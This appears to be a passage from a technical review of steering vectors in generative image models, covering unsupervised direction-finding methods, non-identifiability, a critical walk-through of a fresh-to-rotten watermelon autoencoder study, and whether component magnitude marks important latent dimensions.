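The fourth family of methods starts without a chosen attribute. These methods search for directions that are important in the model by some mathematical criterion, and a person then names each direction after looking at its effects.

GANSpace, from Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, uses principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which a cloud of points is most spread out, then the direction of greatest remaining spread perpendicular to the first, and so on:

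v₁ = the unit vector v that maximises the variance of vᵀw

For StyleGAN, the researchers draw many random starting lists, compute the corresponding points w in W and apply PCA to those points. PCA on Z wouldn't find useful directions, because the points in Z spread equally in all directions. BigGAN has no W, so they apply PCA to the output of an early layer and use linear regression to find the directions in Z that correspond to the components.

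Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight of the 512 PCA coordinates for a generated cat and randomised the rest. The cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly the same, while its appearance and the background changed. When they fixed the coordinates along eight random directions instead, almost everything changed.

Large changes in layout and viewpoint were confined to roughly the first 20 components in every model examined, but a single component often changed several attributes. The second component for faces, for example, turned the head and changed the apparent gender. Applying it only to the first three layers gave a purer rotation.

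PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most, and these may not match the attribute of interest. In the two-number melon example, the first component of all the melons is about (1, −0.1), close to the difference of means, because rot accounts for most of the spread. If the group averages were 0.3 apart instead of 3, the first component would be about (1, −0.3), the direction associated with lighting. An important attribute that accounts for little of the spread can therefore appear in a late component or be split across several.

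The components also reflect the training pictures. Making a car sportier tended to put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. An edit that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on children. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) confirmed that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled. They got less entangled edits with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose coordinates are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated.

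SeFa, the method of *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020), doesn't need any samples. It works directly on the trained weights of the generator. Suppose the first operation on the latent representation is y = Az + b, where A is a table of weights. Moving z by αv then changes y by αAv, whatever the starting image. SeFa looks for the unit vectors that make this change as large as possible:

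v₁ = the unit vector v that maximises ‖Av‖²

*OptGAN* (2022) gives the solutions as the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, which can be calculated without a search. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. In PGGAN, A is the step from the latent representation to the first feature map. In StyleGAN, it is the step from W to the style parameters. BigGAN uses its latent representation in both ways, so SeFa combines the two.

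For the three-pixel melon, with the whole decoder as A, the method finds three directions, the strongest of which is (0.91, 0.29, 0.29). A step of length 1 in this direction brightens both halves of the melon by 21 and the background by 6, which makes it a sensible control for brightness. The vector for rot, (−1, 1, −1), is a mixture of all three directions rather than one of them.

Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues use nearly the same calculation, a singular value decomposition of the weights, for each layer of BigGAN that receives part of the latent representation. Finding all the directions took 327 milliseconds, compared with 14 hours for GANSpace. With steps of the same length, their first 50 directions changed the image 64% more on average than GANSpace's, as measured by a perceptual distance. A larger change isn't necessarily more useful, but they also found that GANSpace's directions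 repeated each other's effects.

In principle, the two methods should agree on a linear first layer with normally distributed inputs, because the layer's outputs vary most in the directions where its weights amplify the inputs most. The differences may therefore come from GANSpace's finite sample and regression, or from the choice of layers.

Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues also give a formula for changes that a user specifies. BigGAN's first layer turns z into a small grid of features, Wz + b, where W is now the layer's table of weights. Let P be the operation that shifts or enlarges this grid. The aim is a vector q for which W(z + q) + b is as close as possible to P(Wz + b), averaged over all z. Since z averages to zero, the answer depends only on the weights:

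q = (WᵀD²W)⁻¹WᵀD²(P − I)b

I stands for leaving the grid unchanged, and D sets how much each position counts. For a shift to the right, for example, D gives the leftmost column zero weight because there is nothing to fill it with. In effect, q moves the layer's average output towards a shifted copy of itself. The resulting zooms and shifts resembled those of Jahanian and colleagues but took a ten-thousandth of the computing time. The formula works only for changes that can be defined on a coarse grid, so it cannot produce a vector for age or freshness.

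### Why different vectors can produce the same change

An attribute score is a single number, while a latent representation has many, so v can be chosen in many ways. Suppose we measure the rottenness of the three-pixel melon by the average darkness of its two halves. The vector (−1, 1, −1) darkens the halves by 10 and 30, or 20 on average, and the vector (0, −2, −2) darkens each half by 20. The two vectors have the same effect on the score even though they are perpendicular.

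The two vectors produce different pictures, since the second darkens the background by 40 and the first does not change it. Looking at the whole image can therefore rule out some vectors that have the same score. Härkönen and colleagues also found that several components in real GANs often gave variations of a similar effect. In text-to-image models, two effective vectors for the same attribute can be almost perpendicular.

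Sometimes different steering vectors even produce the same image. If a decoder uses two latent dimensions only through their sum, z₁ + z₂, then the vectors (1, 1), (2, 0) and (7, −5) all raise the sum by 2 and give exactly the same image. In general, if v₀ is in the null space of J(z), so that J(z)v₀ = 0, adding v₀ to a steering vector has no effect on the image for small steps.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this argument to show that a model's output alone cannot identify one correct steering vector if there is a null space. The argument also applies to image decoders, but because J(z) varies, a direction that has no effect on one image may change another. Only directions that have no effect on any image are completely interchangeable.

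Their experiments are less convincing than the mathematics. In two language models, they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness. On average, this shifted the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below the usual 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. They also compared differences of means with principal components. For sentiment in one model, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. But the tables compare steered texts with each other and not with unsteered text, so two vectors that both had very little effect would also give similar scores.

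Too few examples can also leave a steering vector underdetermined. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA adapters, small sets of add-on weights that each enable an image model to draw one particular face. They encoded each adapter as a latent representation with 79,872 numbers and fitted attribute directions to about 5,734 examples with ridge regression, a linear fit that favours small coefficients. The coefficients could therefore change in more than 74,000 dimensions without affecting the fit to any example. As the researchers acknowledge, the data do not determine a unique direction. Ridge regression selects one by favouring small coefficients.

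The baldness direction still worked. As its strength increased, the hairline receded and then disappeared, while the rest of the face stayed recognisably the same.

Gradient descent also involves a hidden choice, the starting point. If the decoder is linear, each step moves v only in directions that affect the image, so the part of v in the null space keeps its starting value. That value is zero if the search starts from zero and random if it starts from random numbers. With the decoder that uses only z₁ + z₂, a search from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and one from (6, −6) ends at (7, −5).

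## An experiment in full: steering watermelon images between fresh and rotten

González Mora and colleagues used gradient descent through a decoder to learn two steering vectors for watermelon pictures, one from fresh to rotten and one for the reverse. They then tried to reduce each vector to the few latent dimensions that matter for rot. The study is small enough to follow from the data to the final pictures.

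### One watermelon video

The pictures come from FruitQ, a dataset of 11 kinds of fruit. Abayomi-Alli, Damaševičius and colleagues (*FruitQ*, 2023) took frames from YouTube time-lapse videos of decaying fruit and labelled each one by hand. González Mora and colleagues used the 254 watermelon frames, 150 labelled "rotten", 53 "mild" and 51 "good". They converted the frames to grayscale and shrank them from 1280 by 720 pixels to 160 by 90.

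Counting the mild frames as good gives the good group 104 frames, more than half of which show a melon that has started to rot. This probably makes the average difference between the groups smaller than the difference between a fresh melon and a rotten one. It can also put nearly identical pictures in opposite groups, since the last mild frame and the first rotten one may be moments apart.

The dataset's online record, *Fruit Quality Datasets (FruQ-DB)* (2022), lists only one watermelon video, and Abayomi-Alli and colleagues give its length as 55 seconds. So all 254 frames probably show the same scene, at between four and five frames per second.

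Any good frame and any rotten frame therefore form a contrastive pair with the same melon and roughly the same background. But in a single time-lapse, the rotten frames all come late in the video, so the vector would also include any change in the daylight or the camera's position. Abayomi-Alli and colleagues compared the average colour and brightness of whole pictures across the freshness classes and found highly significant differences, apart from a few exceptions involving tomatoes, peppers and grapes. Rot itself changes a fruit's colour, so these differences don't prove that the lighting changed. But they do mean a vector could reproduce part of the difference between fresh and rotten watermelon frames by changing the brightness of the whole picture.

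### The autoencoder and its test frames

The encoder has several convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, followed by a fully connected layer that outputs the 1,000 numbers of the latent representation. The decoder does the reverse. González Mora and colleagues assigned 203 frames at random to training, 25 to validation and 26 to testing, and trained the autoencoder for 70 passes (epochs) through the training frames.

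A random split is risky for video because nearly identical frames can end up in both the training and test sets. If the 254 frames are evenly spaced in one video, each neighbour of a test frame has about an 80% chance of being in the training set, and only about 4% of test frames would have no immediate neighbour there. The autoencoder may therefore reconstruct a test frame well largely because it has learned the frame next to it.

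Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, measured this effect on an animated film, using networks that separate surface colours from shading. Splitting the film by frame instead of by scene raised the test scores of three networks by 1.6 to 2.0 decibels. A gain of 2 decibels means the squared error is more than a third smaller. With longer training, the gap exceeded 10 decibels, which is more than a tenfold difference in squared error.

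Classifiers that do well on a random split of FruitQ can be much less accurate on other pictures. Abayomi-Alli and colleagues trained five image classifiers on a random 80% of the frames from all the fruits. The best, ResNet18, correctly classified 99.8% of the remaining frames. On a separate fruit dataset, a two-class version of ResNet18 reached only 78.0%. MobileNet had the lowest accuracy on the random split, 96.3%, but the highest on the other dataset, 81.5%. The other dataset has different fruits and messier backgrounds, so near-duplicate frames can explain only part of the drop.

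The number of frames also overstates how varied the data are. *Rethinking Evaluation for Video Capsule Endoscopy* (Regmi and Jha, 2026) trained 19 classifiers on pictures taken by cameras that patients swallow. Raising the maximum number of source videos per class from four to eight, while keeping the training set at 2,010 frames, improved the scores of 17 classifiers. But overlap between training and test videos did not always inflate the results. One network scored 0.442 on the full test set, where about 22% of the frames came from videos also used in training, and 0.456 without those frames.

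Such a check isn't possible within the watermelon dataset, because all the frames come from one video and removing it would leave none. Testing the autoencoder or the steering vectors on a different melon requires new pictures.

The latent space also has 1,000 dimensions, which is a lot for 203 training frames. The latent representations of these frames can differ in at most 202 independent directions. They don't vary at all in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 798, so the training data do little to constrain what the decoder does there. A steering vector that changes a few hand-picked dimensions will usually move an image's latent representation partly in these directions.

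### Learning the vector

For the fresh-to-rotten vector, the search through the frozen decoder repeats these steps:

1. Encode a batch of good frames and a batch of rotten frames. Call their latent representations z₀ and z₁.
2. Add the current v to every z₀.
3. Decode both batches, which gives steered pictures g(z₀ + v) and rotten targets g(z₁).
4. Compare each steered picture with its target using the VGG16 perceptual loss.
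5. Backpropagate the loss through the decoder and change v slightly to reduce it.

In the notation used earlier, the search looks for

v* = argmin over v of the average of Σⱼ ‖φⱼ(g(z₁)) − φⱼ(g(z₀ + v))‖²

where φⱼ stands for the activations in VGG16, taken from four successive blocks of layers. The strength α is 1 during training. The target is the decoder's reconstruction of the rotten frame, not the original frame, so v doesn't have to make up for detail that the autoencoder loses. For the opposite vector, the good and rotten frames swap places.

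The updates use Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each component separately. With the study's learning rate of 0.005, the first update changes each component by about 0.005, regardless of the gradient's size.

The search does not use an attribute classifier. The researchers present this as an advantage over methods that do, because a classifier's mistakes can end up in the edits. The method still needs labels to sort the frames into two groups.

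A simplified case shows what the search is doing. Suppose that the decoder and VGG16 were both linear, and let A be the table that converts a change in z into a change in the VGG16 activations. The loss for one pair would be

‖A(z₁ − z₀ − v)‖²

and its average over all pairs would be smallest when

Av = A(μ₊ − μ₋)

The difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋, satisfies this equation exactly. In the linear case, subtracting the means therefore gives a vector as good as any that hundreds of epochs of training could find. The real networks are not linear, so training may find a better vector, but González Mora and colleagues did not compare the two. The comparison would take almost no extra work, since it needs only the latent representations and labels they already had.

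The linear case also shows why we shouldn't expect the loss to reach zero. The same vector has to turn each good frame into every rotten frame it is paired with, and those rotten frames differ from one another.

The researchers trained the fresh-to-rotten vector for 500 epochs and the rotten-to-fresh vector for 225. Despite the longer training, the fresh-to-rotten search was less stable and ended with a higher loss. The researchers suggest that a lower learning rate could help. The training data may also contribute, since the 150 rotten frames probably cover a longer stretch of the video than the 104 fresh ones and vary more.

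The fresh-to-rotten vector made a fresh watermelon look mouldy and shrunken, with darker tones overall. The rotten-to-fresh vector reduced these signs of decay but also darkened the background, a change unrelated to freshness.

González Mora and colleagues suspect that the loss is partly responsible for the darker background. They trained the autoencoder with the perceptual loss plus a pixel error but used only the perceptual loss for the steering vectors, and they propose adding the pixel error there too. This would penalise the darkening if the background has the same brightness throughout the video. But if the background is darker in the good frames, the targets are darker too, and the pixel error would reward the darkening. Comparing the average background brightness in the two groups of frames would show which is the case.

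### Fifty runs in each direction

To test whether the search gives the same result each time, the researchers ran it 50 times in each direction with different random seeds. This produced 100 vectors with 1,000 components each.

They compared the vectors using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. Then they applied k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, to the positions in the t-SNE plot. To choose that number, they looked at how the total squared distance between the points and their cluster centres fell as the number of clusters increased. The curve bent sharply at two clusters for the fresh-to-rotten vectors but had no clear bend for the rotten-to-fresh vectors.

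The researchers conclude that the fresh-to-rotten search has two equally valid solutions, probably because the loss has more than one local minimum (a point where any small change increases the loss). The rotten-to-fresh runs did not form separate clusters, which the researchers take as a sign that those runs converged on one solution.

The plots are weak evidence for either conclusion. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a plot with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation. In one example, t-SNE produced two distinct clusters from points that were all nearly the same distance apart. Running k-means on the plot can't correct such an error, because this only measures how well the plotted points separate.

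A single cloud of points also doesn't mean that the runs agree, because fifty unrelated random vectors wouldn't form clusters either. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, those vectors would be nearly the same distance from one another, and Bergam and colleagues show that t-SNE plots are especially unstable for data of this kind.

Computing the cosine similarity between every pair of runs would be a more direct test. Consistently high values would show that the runs converged, while two real clusters would have high similarities within each cluster and lower ones between the two. The study doesn't report these values.

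Two different solutions would not be surprising in themselves, because effective vectors for the same attribute can be almost perpendicular. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) reports this for "smile" and "anime", but it compared its vectors with those from another method, SAEdit, while the watermelon runs differed only in their random seeds.

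### From 1,000 components to 20 and 10

The next stage combines the 50 runs in each direction into one vector and removes most of its components. The following invented example, with five latent dimensions, illustrates the four steps.

| Dimension | Fresh to rotten, mean of 50 runs | Rotten to fresh, mean of 50 runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −8 | Kept |
| B | 0.1 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) | Set to zero by the t-test |
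| C | 3 | 2 | Set to zero because the signs match |
| D | −4 | 5 | Kept |
| E | 1 | −1.5 | Set to zero because it is small |

Doubling what remains gives a fresh-to-rotten vector of (12, 0, 0, −8, 0).

**The t-test.** For each latent dimension, the researchers took the 50 values from the repeated runs and tested whether their mean differs from zero. The test statistic is

t = m / (s / √50)

where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation of the 50 values. If the test found no significant difference from zero, they set the component to zero. Otherwise they used the mean.

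Averaging over 50 runs is a sensible way to remove randomness left over from training. For example, random starting values that remain in dimensions with no effect on the picture would tend to cancel out.

But the test is easy to pass. The paper gives no significance level, but at the common 5% level, a dimension would pass with a mean only 0.28 standard deviations from zero, and about 50 out of 1,000 dimensions with a true mean of zero would pass by chance. All the runs also use the same decoder and the same video, so the test measures how repeatable the training is. It can't show that a different melon would give the same vector.

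The mean includes every run, so the test is not a robust protection against outlier solutions such as the second cluster, although González Mora and colleagues describe it as one. Suppose that 35 runs give a component of 4 and the other 15 give −4. The mean is 1.6, a value that no run produced, and t is about 3.1, so the component passes at the 5% level. The average of two good solutions is also good with a linear decoder but may not be with a real one, so it would be safer to average the runs within each cluster separately.

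The second step, the sign filter, sets a dimension to zero in both averaged vectors if it has the same sign in each. The reasoning is that if raising a dimension helps make a melon rotten, lowering it should help make the melon fresh. The researchers acknowledge that this may discard relevant dimensions, such as one that affects the intensity of a shadow.

This filter would remove nothing from difference-of-means vectors, because swapping the two groups exactly negates every component. The number of dimensions it removes from the two learned vectors therefore indicates how far their signs are from being opposite. If the signs were unrelated, about half of the nonzero dimensions would match by chance. The researchers show the filtered vectors as heatmaps and note that they contain more zeros than before, but don't give a count.

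In the last two steps, the researchers kept only the components with the largest magnitudes and multiplied them by a constant. They tried keeping 100%, 10%, 2% and 1% of the 1,000 dimensions, each with multipliers of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. This gave a grid of 16 edited pictures for each direction, and they picked the best by eye.

To make the fresh melon rotten, they chose 2% of the dimensions, or 20, at double strength. In their judgement, the edited melon was less blurry than with the full vector and had mould in the right places, and the background changed little or not at all. To make the rotten melon fresh, they chose 1%, or 10 dimensions, also at double strength. They considered this edit better than the full vector's because it left fewer marks where the mould had been, but the background was noticeably darker. Across the grid, the background got darker as they kept more dimensions or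 raised the multiplier.

A sparse steering vector plausibly gives a cleaner picture. Hundreds of small components can together cause changes unrelated to rot, and removing the components prevents those changes. The multiplier then restores some of the lost strength. But the best of 16 pictures will tend to look good partly because someone chose it, so the chosen settings need to be tested on pictures that weren't used to choose them.

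The result is also weaker evidence about the number of dimensions needed than it seems. If all the frames come from one video, the time alone is enough to identify each one. The 1,000 latent dimensions therefore probably carry much of the same information, and many different groups of 20 might move the picture towards a later point in the video. The researchers did not try 20 randomly chosen dimensions with a steering vector of the same length, so the experiment doesn't establish that component magnitude is a good way to choose dimensions.

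### Four shared dimensions, then two

Four latent dimensions were among both the 20 chosen for fresh to rotten and the 10 chosen for rotten to fresh. González Mora and colleagues list these components for them:

| Latent dimension | Fresh to rotten | Rotten to fresh |
|---|---|---|
| 239 | 11.31 | −20.19 |
| 303 | −5.24 | 5.66 |
| 922 | 10.73 | −17.01 |
| 947 | 6.07 | −5.56 |

Random groups of 20 and 10 dimensions, drawn from 1,000, would share 20 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.2 dimensions on average. The filters had already removed some candidates, but even if only 300 were left, the expected overlap would be about 0.7. The overlap of four is therefore good evidence that the two searches have something in common. The opposite signs are not further evidence, because the sign filter had removed every dimension without them.

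However, the searches may have something other than rot in common. If some latent dimensions take much larger values than others across all the frames, both directions could have large components along those dimensions.

The researchers then built an interface with a slider for each of the four dimensions and moved the sliders to see their effect. They concluded that two dimensions were enough to change a melon from fresh to rotten or back, but the paper is inconsistent about which two.

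In most places, including its answer to one of the explainability questions, the paper names dimensions 239 and 922. The figure showing the edits also uses these two, with 303 and 947 switched off. But in the text describing the figure, 303 and 947 are the pair that makes a rotten melon fresh, using their "original positive steering values".

The signs conflict as well. According to the figure's caption, moving the sliders for 239 and 922 to negative values makes the melon rotten and moving them to positive values makes it fresh, but the table has the signs reversed. The table also doesn't fit the claim about 303 and 947, since only one of them has a positive value for changing rotten to fresh.

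Two mistakes would explain these inconsistencies. If the table's column headings are swapped, 239 and 922 have the positive values 11.31 and 10.73 for rotten to fresh, which matches the caption. If "303 and 947" should also read "239 and 922", the sentence about positive values is correct too. This is only the simplest explanation, so anyone repeating the experiment should try both pairs in both directions.

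The researchers also had to adjust the two-dimension edit by hand. The original values made a rotten melon fresh, but they had to double them to make a fresh melon rotten. As with the grid, they judged success only by how the pictures looked to them, and they go on to treat these dimensions as an explanation of how the model produces rot.

### Measuring the edits and extending the method

González Mora and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs quantitative tests and suggest using a classifier to check whether an edited picture has the intended attribute. They could also measure the edits with the perceptual loss they already used, by setting aside part of the video, steering the good frames in it and computing the average loss against the rotten ones. Running this test on the full vector, the 20-dimension vector, the two-dimension vector and the difference of means would show how much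 each simplification worsens the edits. The test would not show whether any of these vectors works on another melon, because the frames come from one scene.

The method also handles only attributes that are either present or absent, and mild rot was never a target. It might appear at an intermediate strength, but the researchers say that recognising it would require a separate classifier. The time-lapse allows a simpler check because it contains real pictures of the melon partway through its decay. If steering at half strength gives a picture close to these mild frames, the straight line through the latent space follows the actual process fairly well, but not if it gives a fresh melon with a faint overlay of mould. This test would require keeping the mild frames out of the good group during training.

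Steering vectors could pose privacy risks. Someone with access to a model's latent space could use them to help copy the model or to uncover links between sensitive attributes in its training data. The researchers also suggest that how well a vector edits a known picture might reveal whether that picture was in the training set. They did not test any of these attacks.

The researchers tested the method on one autoencoder and plan to try colour images, more varied subjects and other kinds of generative model. Diffusion models would need a different procedure because they build an image over many denoising steps, and adding a vector to one latent representation once may not be enough. The researchers suggest either training several steering vectors for use between the steps or appending the vector to the latent representation instead of adding it.

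## Does a large component mark an important dimension?

González Mora and colleagues cut their steering vectors from 1,000 components to 20 and 10 by keeping the largest. Their reason is that the components with the largest absolute values in their words "have the most significant perceptual impact", and they treat each component's magnitude as a relevance score for its latent dimension. The argument needs four premises:

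1. The components are in comparable units, so a component of 5 in one dimension is a bigger step than 0.2 in another.
2. The decoder responds about equally to steps of the same size in different dimensions.
3. Single dimensions are the right units for describing how the model represents an attribute.
4. The vector is stable, so another search or another set of images would give roughly the same components.

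### Units and decoder sensitivity

Suppose a decoder has two latent dimensions and draws a single pixel with brightness 10z₁ + 0.1z₂. Adding the steering vector (0.2, 5) brightens the pixel by 2.5. Ranking the dimensions by magnitude puts z₂ first, because 5 is 25 times as large as 0.2. But z₁ contributes 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 of this increase, and z₂ only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Keeping only z₂ would lose four fifths of the edit.

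The ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If the encoder divides its second number by 100 and the decoder multiplies that number by 100 before using it, every image stays the same. In the new units, the brightness is 10z₁ + 10z₂ and the same edit is (0.2, 0.05), so ranking by magnitude now puts z₁ first.

More generally, the encoder can multiply each zᵢ by any positive number dᵢ if the decoder divides by it again. The component vᵢ then becomes dᵢvᵢ, so choosing dᵢ suitably can put any dimension with a nonzero component at the top of the ranking. The watermelon autoencoder has a fully connected layer on each side of the latent representation, and the weights of these layers can include the factors. This would still work with a ReLU between the layers, because ReLU(dx) = d·ReLU(x) when d is positive. Rolínek and colleagues make the same point about linear autoencoders, where rescaling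 the latent space leaves the reconstruction error at its minimum.

Training settles on a scale for each dimension, but the reconstruction error doesn't favour one scale over another. The scale is more constrained in a VAE, because a penalty term pulls the latent values towards a standard deviation of 1. But Rolínek and colleagues describe how a VAE typically "shuts down" some latent dimensions by filling them with noise, which the decoder ignores. A component in such a dimension has no effect on the image, however large it is.

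A simple remedy is to multiply each component by the decoder's sensitivity to that dimension:

rᵢ = |vᵢ| · ‖∂g/∂zᵢ‖

The second factor measures how much the whole image changes per unit of zᵢ, for a small step. In the example, the scores are 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which puts the two dimensions in the correct order. Rescaling doesn't change the scores, because it multiplies one factor by dᵢ and divides the other by dᵢ. For the watermelon decoder, estimating all the sensitivities around one picture would take about 1,000 extra decodings, each with one latent dimension slightly raised.

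The remedy would hardly matter if decoders were about equally sensitive in every direction. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured this in several GANs. For a direction v, they calculated

rate(v) = vᵀHv / vᵀv, with H = JᵀJ

where J is the table of how fast a vision network's features change with each latent dimension. The eigenvectors of H are the directions with separate effects on these features, and each eigenvalue is the rate along its eigenvector.

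The eigenvalues within a single GAN spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. Since the rate is a squared quantity, the size of the change itself varies by a factor of roughly 300 to 100,000. A small share of the directions accounts for nearly all of the total:

| Latent space | Dimensions | Directions that make up 99% of the total rate |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 256 | 10 |
| PGGAN, faces | 512 | 57 |
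| StyleGAN, faces, Z | 512 | 12 |
| StyleGAN, faces, W | 512 | 124 |

People see the difference too. Wang and Ponce showed 185 participants images from four GANs before and after a step in latent space. Participants reported a change 93.5% of the time for the ten most sensitive directions and 48.5% of the time for the ten least sensitive, even though the steps in the least sensitive directions were 5 to 10 times longer.

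The sensitivities are fairly consistent from one image to another. Wang and Ponce compared them at different points in each latent space on a logarithmic scale and found average correlations of 0.93 in BigGAN and 0.87 to 0.90 in W, but only 0.62 to 0.73 in StyleGAN's Z. An average over a sample of images should therefore be adequate for the remedy in BigGAN and W, but cruder in Z.

These results concern eigenvectors, but a single latent dimension usually isn't one. If the axes have no special orientation, each dimension mixes many sensitive and insensitive eigenvectors, and its rate is an average of theirs. Wang and Ponce show that the variance of the rate across random directions is only 2/(n + 2) times the variance among the eigenvalues, where n is the number of dimensions. For BigGAN, this factor is less than 1%. They call this effect an "illusion of isotropy" and suggest it is one reason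 researchers had rarely discussed the uneven sensitivities.

This supports the second premise but weakens the third. Single dimensions can have similar sensitivities because each one mixes many effects, but that mixing makes a single dimension a poor unit for explaining an attribute.

### Rotating the axes

Rotating a latent space and reversing the rotation in the decoder leaves every image unchanged, as the earlier example with faces showed. It also changes the size of every component. Rotating the two-dimensional example by 45 degrees gives the last row of this table:

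| Version of the same model | Steering vector | Sensitivities | Contributions to brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.2, 5) | 10 and 0.1 | 2.0 and 0.5 |
| Second dimension rescaled | (0.2, 0.05) | 10 and 10 | 2.0 and 0.5 |
| Original rotated by 45 degrees | (3.68, −3.39) | 7.14 and 7.00 | 26.3 and −23.8 |

All three versions brighten the pixel by 2.5. In the rotated one, the sensitivities are nearly equal, as the second premise requires, but neither component reveals much about the edit. Each contribution is about ten times as large as the total, and the two almost cancel. Keeping only the larger component would brighten the pixel by 26.3.

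Multiplying components by sensitivities doesn't help here, because it scores each dimension as if the others didn't change. It misses dimensions that matter because they cancel another dimension's unwanted effects. The three-pixel melon has the same problem. The three components of its steering vector (−1, 1, −1) are equal in magnitude, and the sensitivities are 28.3 for z₁ and 14.1 for each of the others, so multiplying them ranks z₁ first. But changing z₁ alone darkens both halves by 20, whereas the full edit darkens the left half by 10 and the right by 30. The second dimension belongs in the vector because it brightens the left half, which makes the darkening uneven, and cancels the third dimension's effect on the background.

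Rotation also changes how many dimensions an attribute seems to need. In a 1,000-dimensional space, one rotation puts an entire steering vector into a single dimension, while another spreads it evenly over all 1,000, so that each component has about 3% of the vector's length. Both versions of the model produce identical images. If a model allows such rotations, a claim that rot depends on 20 of its 1,000 dimensions partly reflects the model's axes.

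Whether a model allows them depends on its architecture:

- A plain autoencoder allows any rotation if its latent layer is linear. A ReLU on that layer rules out most of them, because rotation produces negative numbers. Rescaling and reordering remain possible.
- A GAN allows rotations of Z if the starting numbers come from a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, since the first layer can reverse them.
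- A VAE's independent noise in each dimension prevents free rotation. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) reports that, for linear models, this fixes the axes except for their order and signs. When the noise could be correlated across dimensions, the axes pointed in arbitrary directions.
- In StyleGAN's style space, each channel scales one feature map, so a rotation would mix numbers that the generator uses separately.

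Even fixed axes may not match attributes that people name. We need experiments to check whether they do, and colour is a good attribute to test because it is easy to measure.

### Colour in the latent spaces of current autoencoders

In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the autoencoders behind five text-to-image models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and FLUX.2. Each autoencoder compresses an image into a grid with between 4 and 32 numbers at every position. A channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole grid. The researchers encoded an image, added a constant δ to one channel at every position and decoded the result.

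For small values of δ, the picture changed colour and kept its content. Each channel shifted the colour in a consistent direction, so single channels have some meaning. But a channel usually produced a mixture of colours, and several channels could produce similar shifts. For example, two channels might both turn the image green. If a steering vector for "greener" used both, its components would show how the shift is split between them, and neither would be the single channel for green.

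The range was limited too. As δ grew, the colour difference rose steadily, while structural similarity, measured on grayscale versions of the images, stayed close to 1 at first and then fell as edges and textures changed. This matters for sparse steering vectors because González Mora and colleagues doubled the few components they kept, and a dimension that affects one attribute over a short distance may affect several when moved further.

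The exception came from autoencoders with only three channels that the researchers trained on small photographs. One channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled opposing pairs of colours, red against green and blue against yellow. Rolínek and colleagues' analysis predicts this for a VAE, but the plain autoencoder did the same, although its training objective favours no particular orientation. So the axes of a trained latent space aren't necessarily arbitrary, even when the space could mathematically be rotated. Brightness and these opposing colours are the main independent ways colour varies in natural photographs, so attributes like freshness may not align as neatly with single channels.

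For the larger autoencoders, Santamaria and colleagues looked for combinations of channels instead. They shifted each channel by several amounts within seven reference objects and measured how much lightness, red–green and blue–yellow changed per unit of shift. A singular value decomposition of these slopes gave three directions, one for brightness and two for colour. Like the remedy above, this calculation uses decoder sensitivities, but it measures the sensitivity of a chosen attribute and allows for overlapping channels.

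Steering along these directions helped models draw objects in colours that a prompt specified as numerical codes. On one list of colours, FLUX's accuracy rose from 6% to 81%, compared with 52% for another method, NumColor. On a second list, NumColor was more accurate, at 48% to 43%. The gains from steering also depend on a small network trained to choose the length of each step, which is needed because the same step changes different starting colours by different amounts.

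In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for FLUX using a different method. They encoded 400 plain-coloured images, averaged each latent representation over the grid and applied PCA. Three components accounted for all the variance. The first ran from light to dark, and the other two arranged the hues in a circle, with stronger colours further from the centre. They found similar arrangements in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image.

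Plain colours vary in only three ways, but a nonlinear encoder could have mapped them onto a curved surface that needs more than three components. Santamaria and colleagues used natural images because, they argue, plain images show where colours lie in the latent space but not how colour mixes with shapes and textures. In both studies, the most useful units for colour are directions that combine several channels.

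### How the search affects the components

Many vectors can produce the same edit, and the search method determines which one is found. In the example with brightness 10z₁ + 0.1z₂, suppose the search starts from zero and the target is a brightness increase of 2.5.

Plain gradient descent changes each component in proportion to its effect on the pixel, so z₁ moves 100 times as fast as z₂. The search ends at about (0.25, 0.0025). Magnitude ranks the dimensions correctly, and their contributions differ by a factor of 10,000. Magnitude can be a good guide to importance when the search starts from zero and changes the most sensitive dimensions most.

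González Mora and colleagues used Adam, which largely removes this preference. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define the step for each component as

step = −η · m̂ / √v̂

where η is the learning rate, m̂ is a running average of that component's gradient and v̂ is a running average of its square. (Both averages include a correction for their start at zero.) Multiplying a component's gradient by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 100, so the step stays the same. A dimension with little effect on the image moves as fast as one with a large effect, provided that its gradient is equally consistent.

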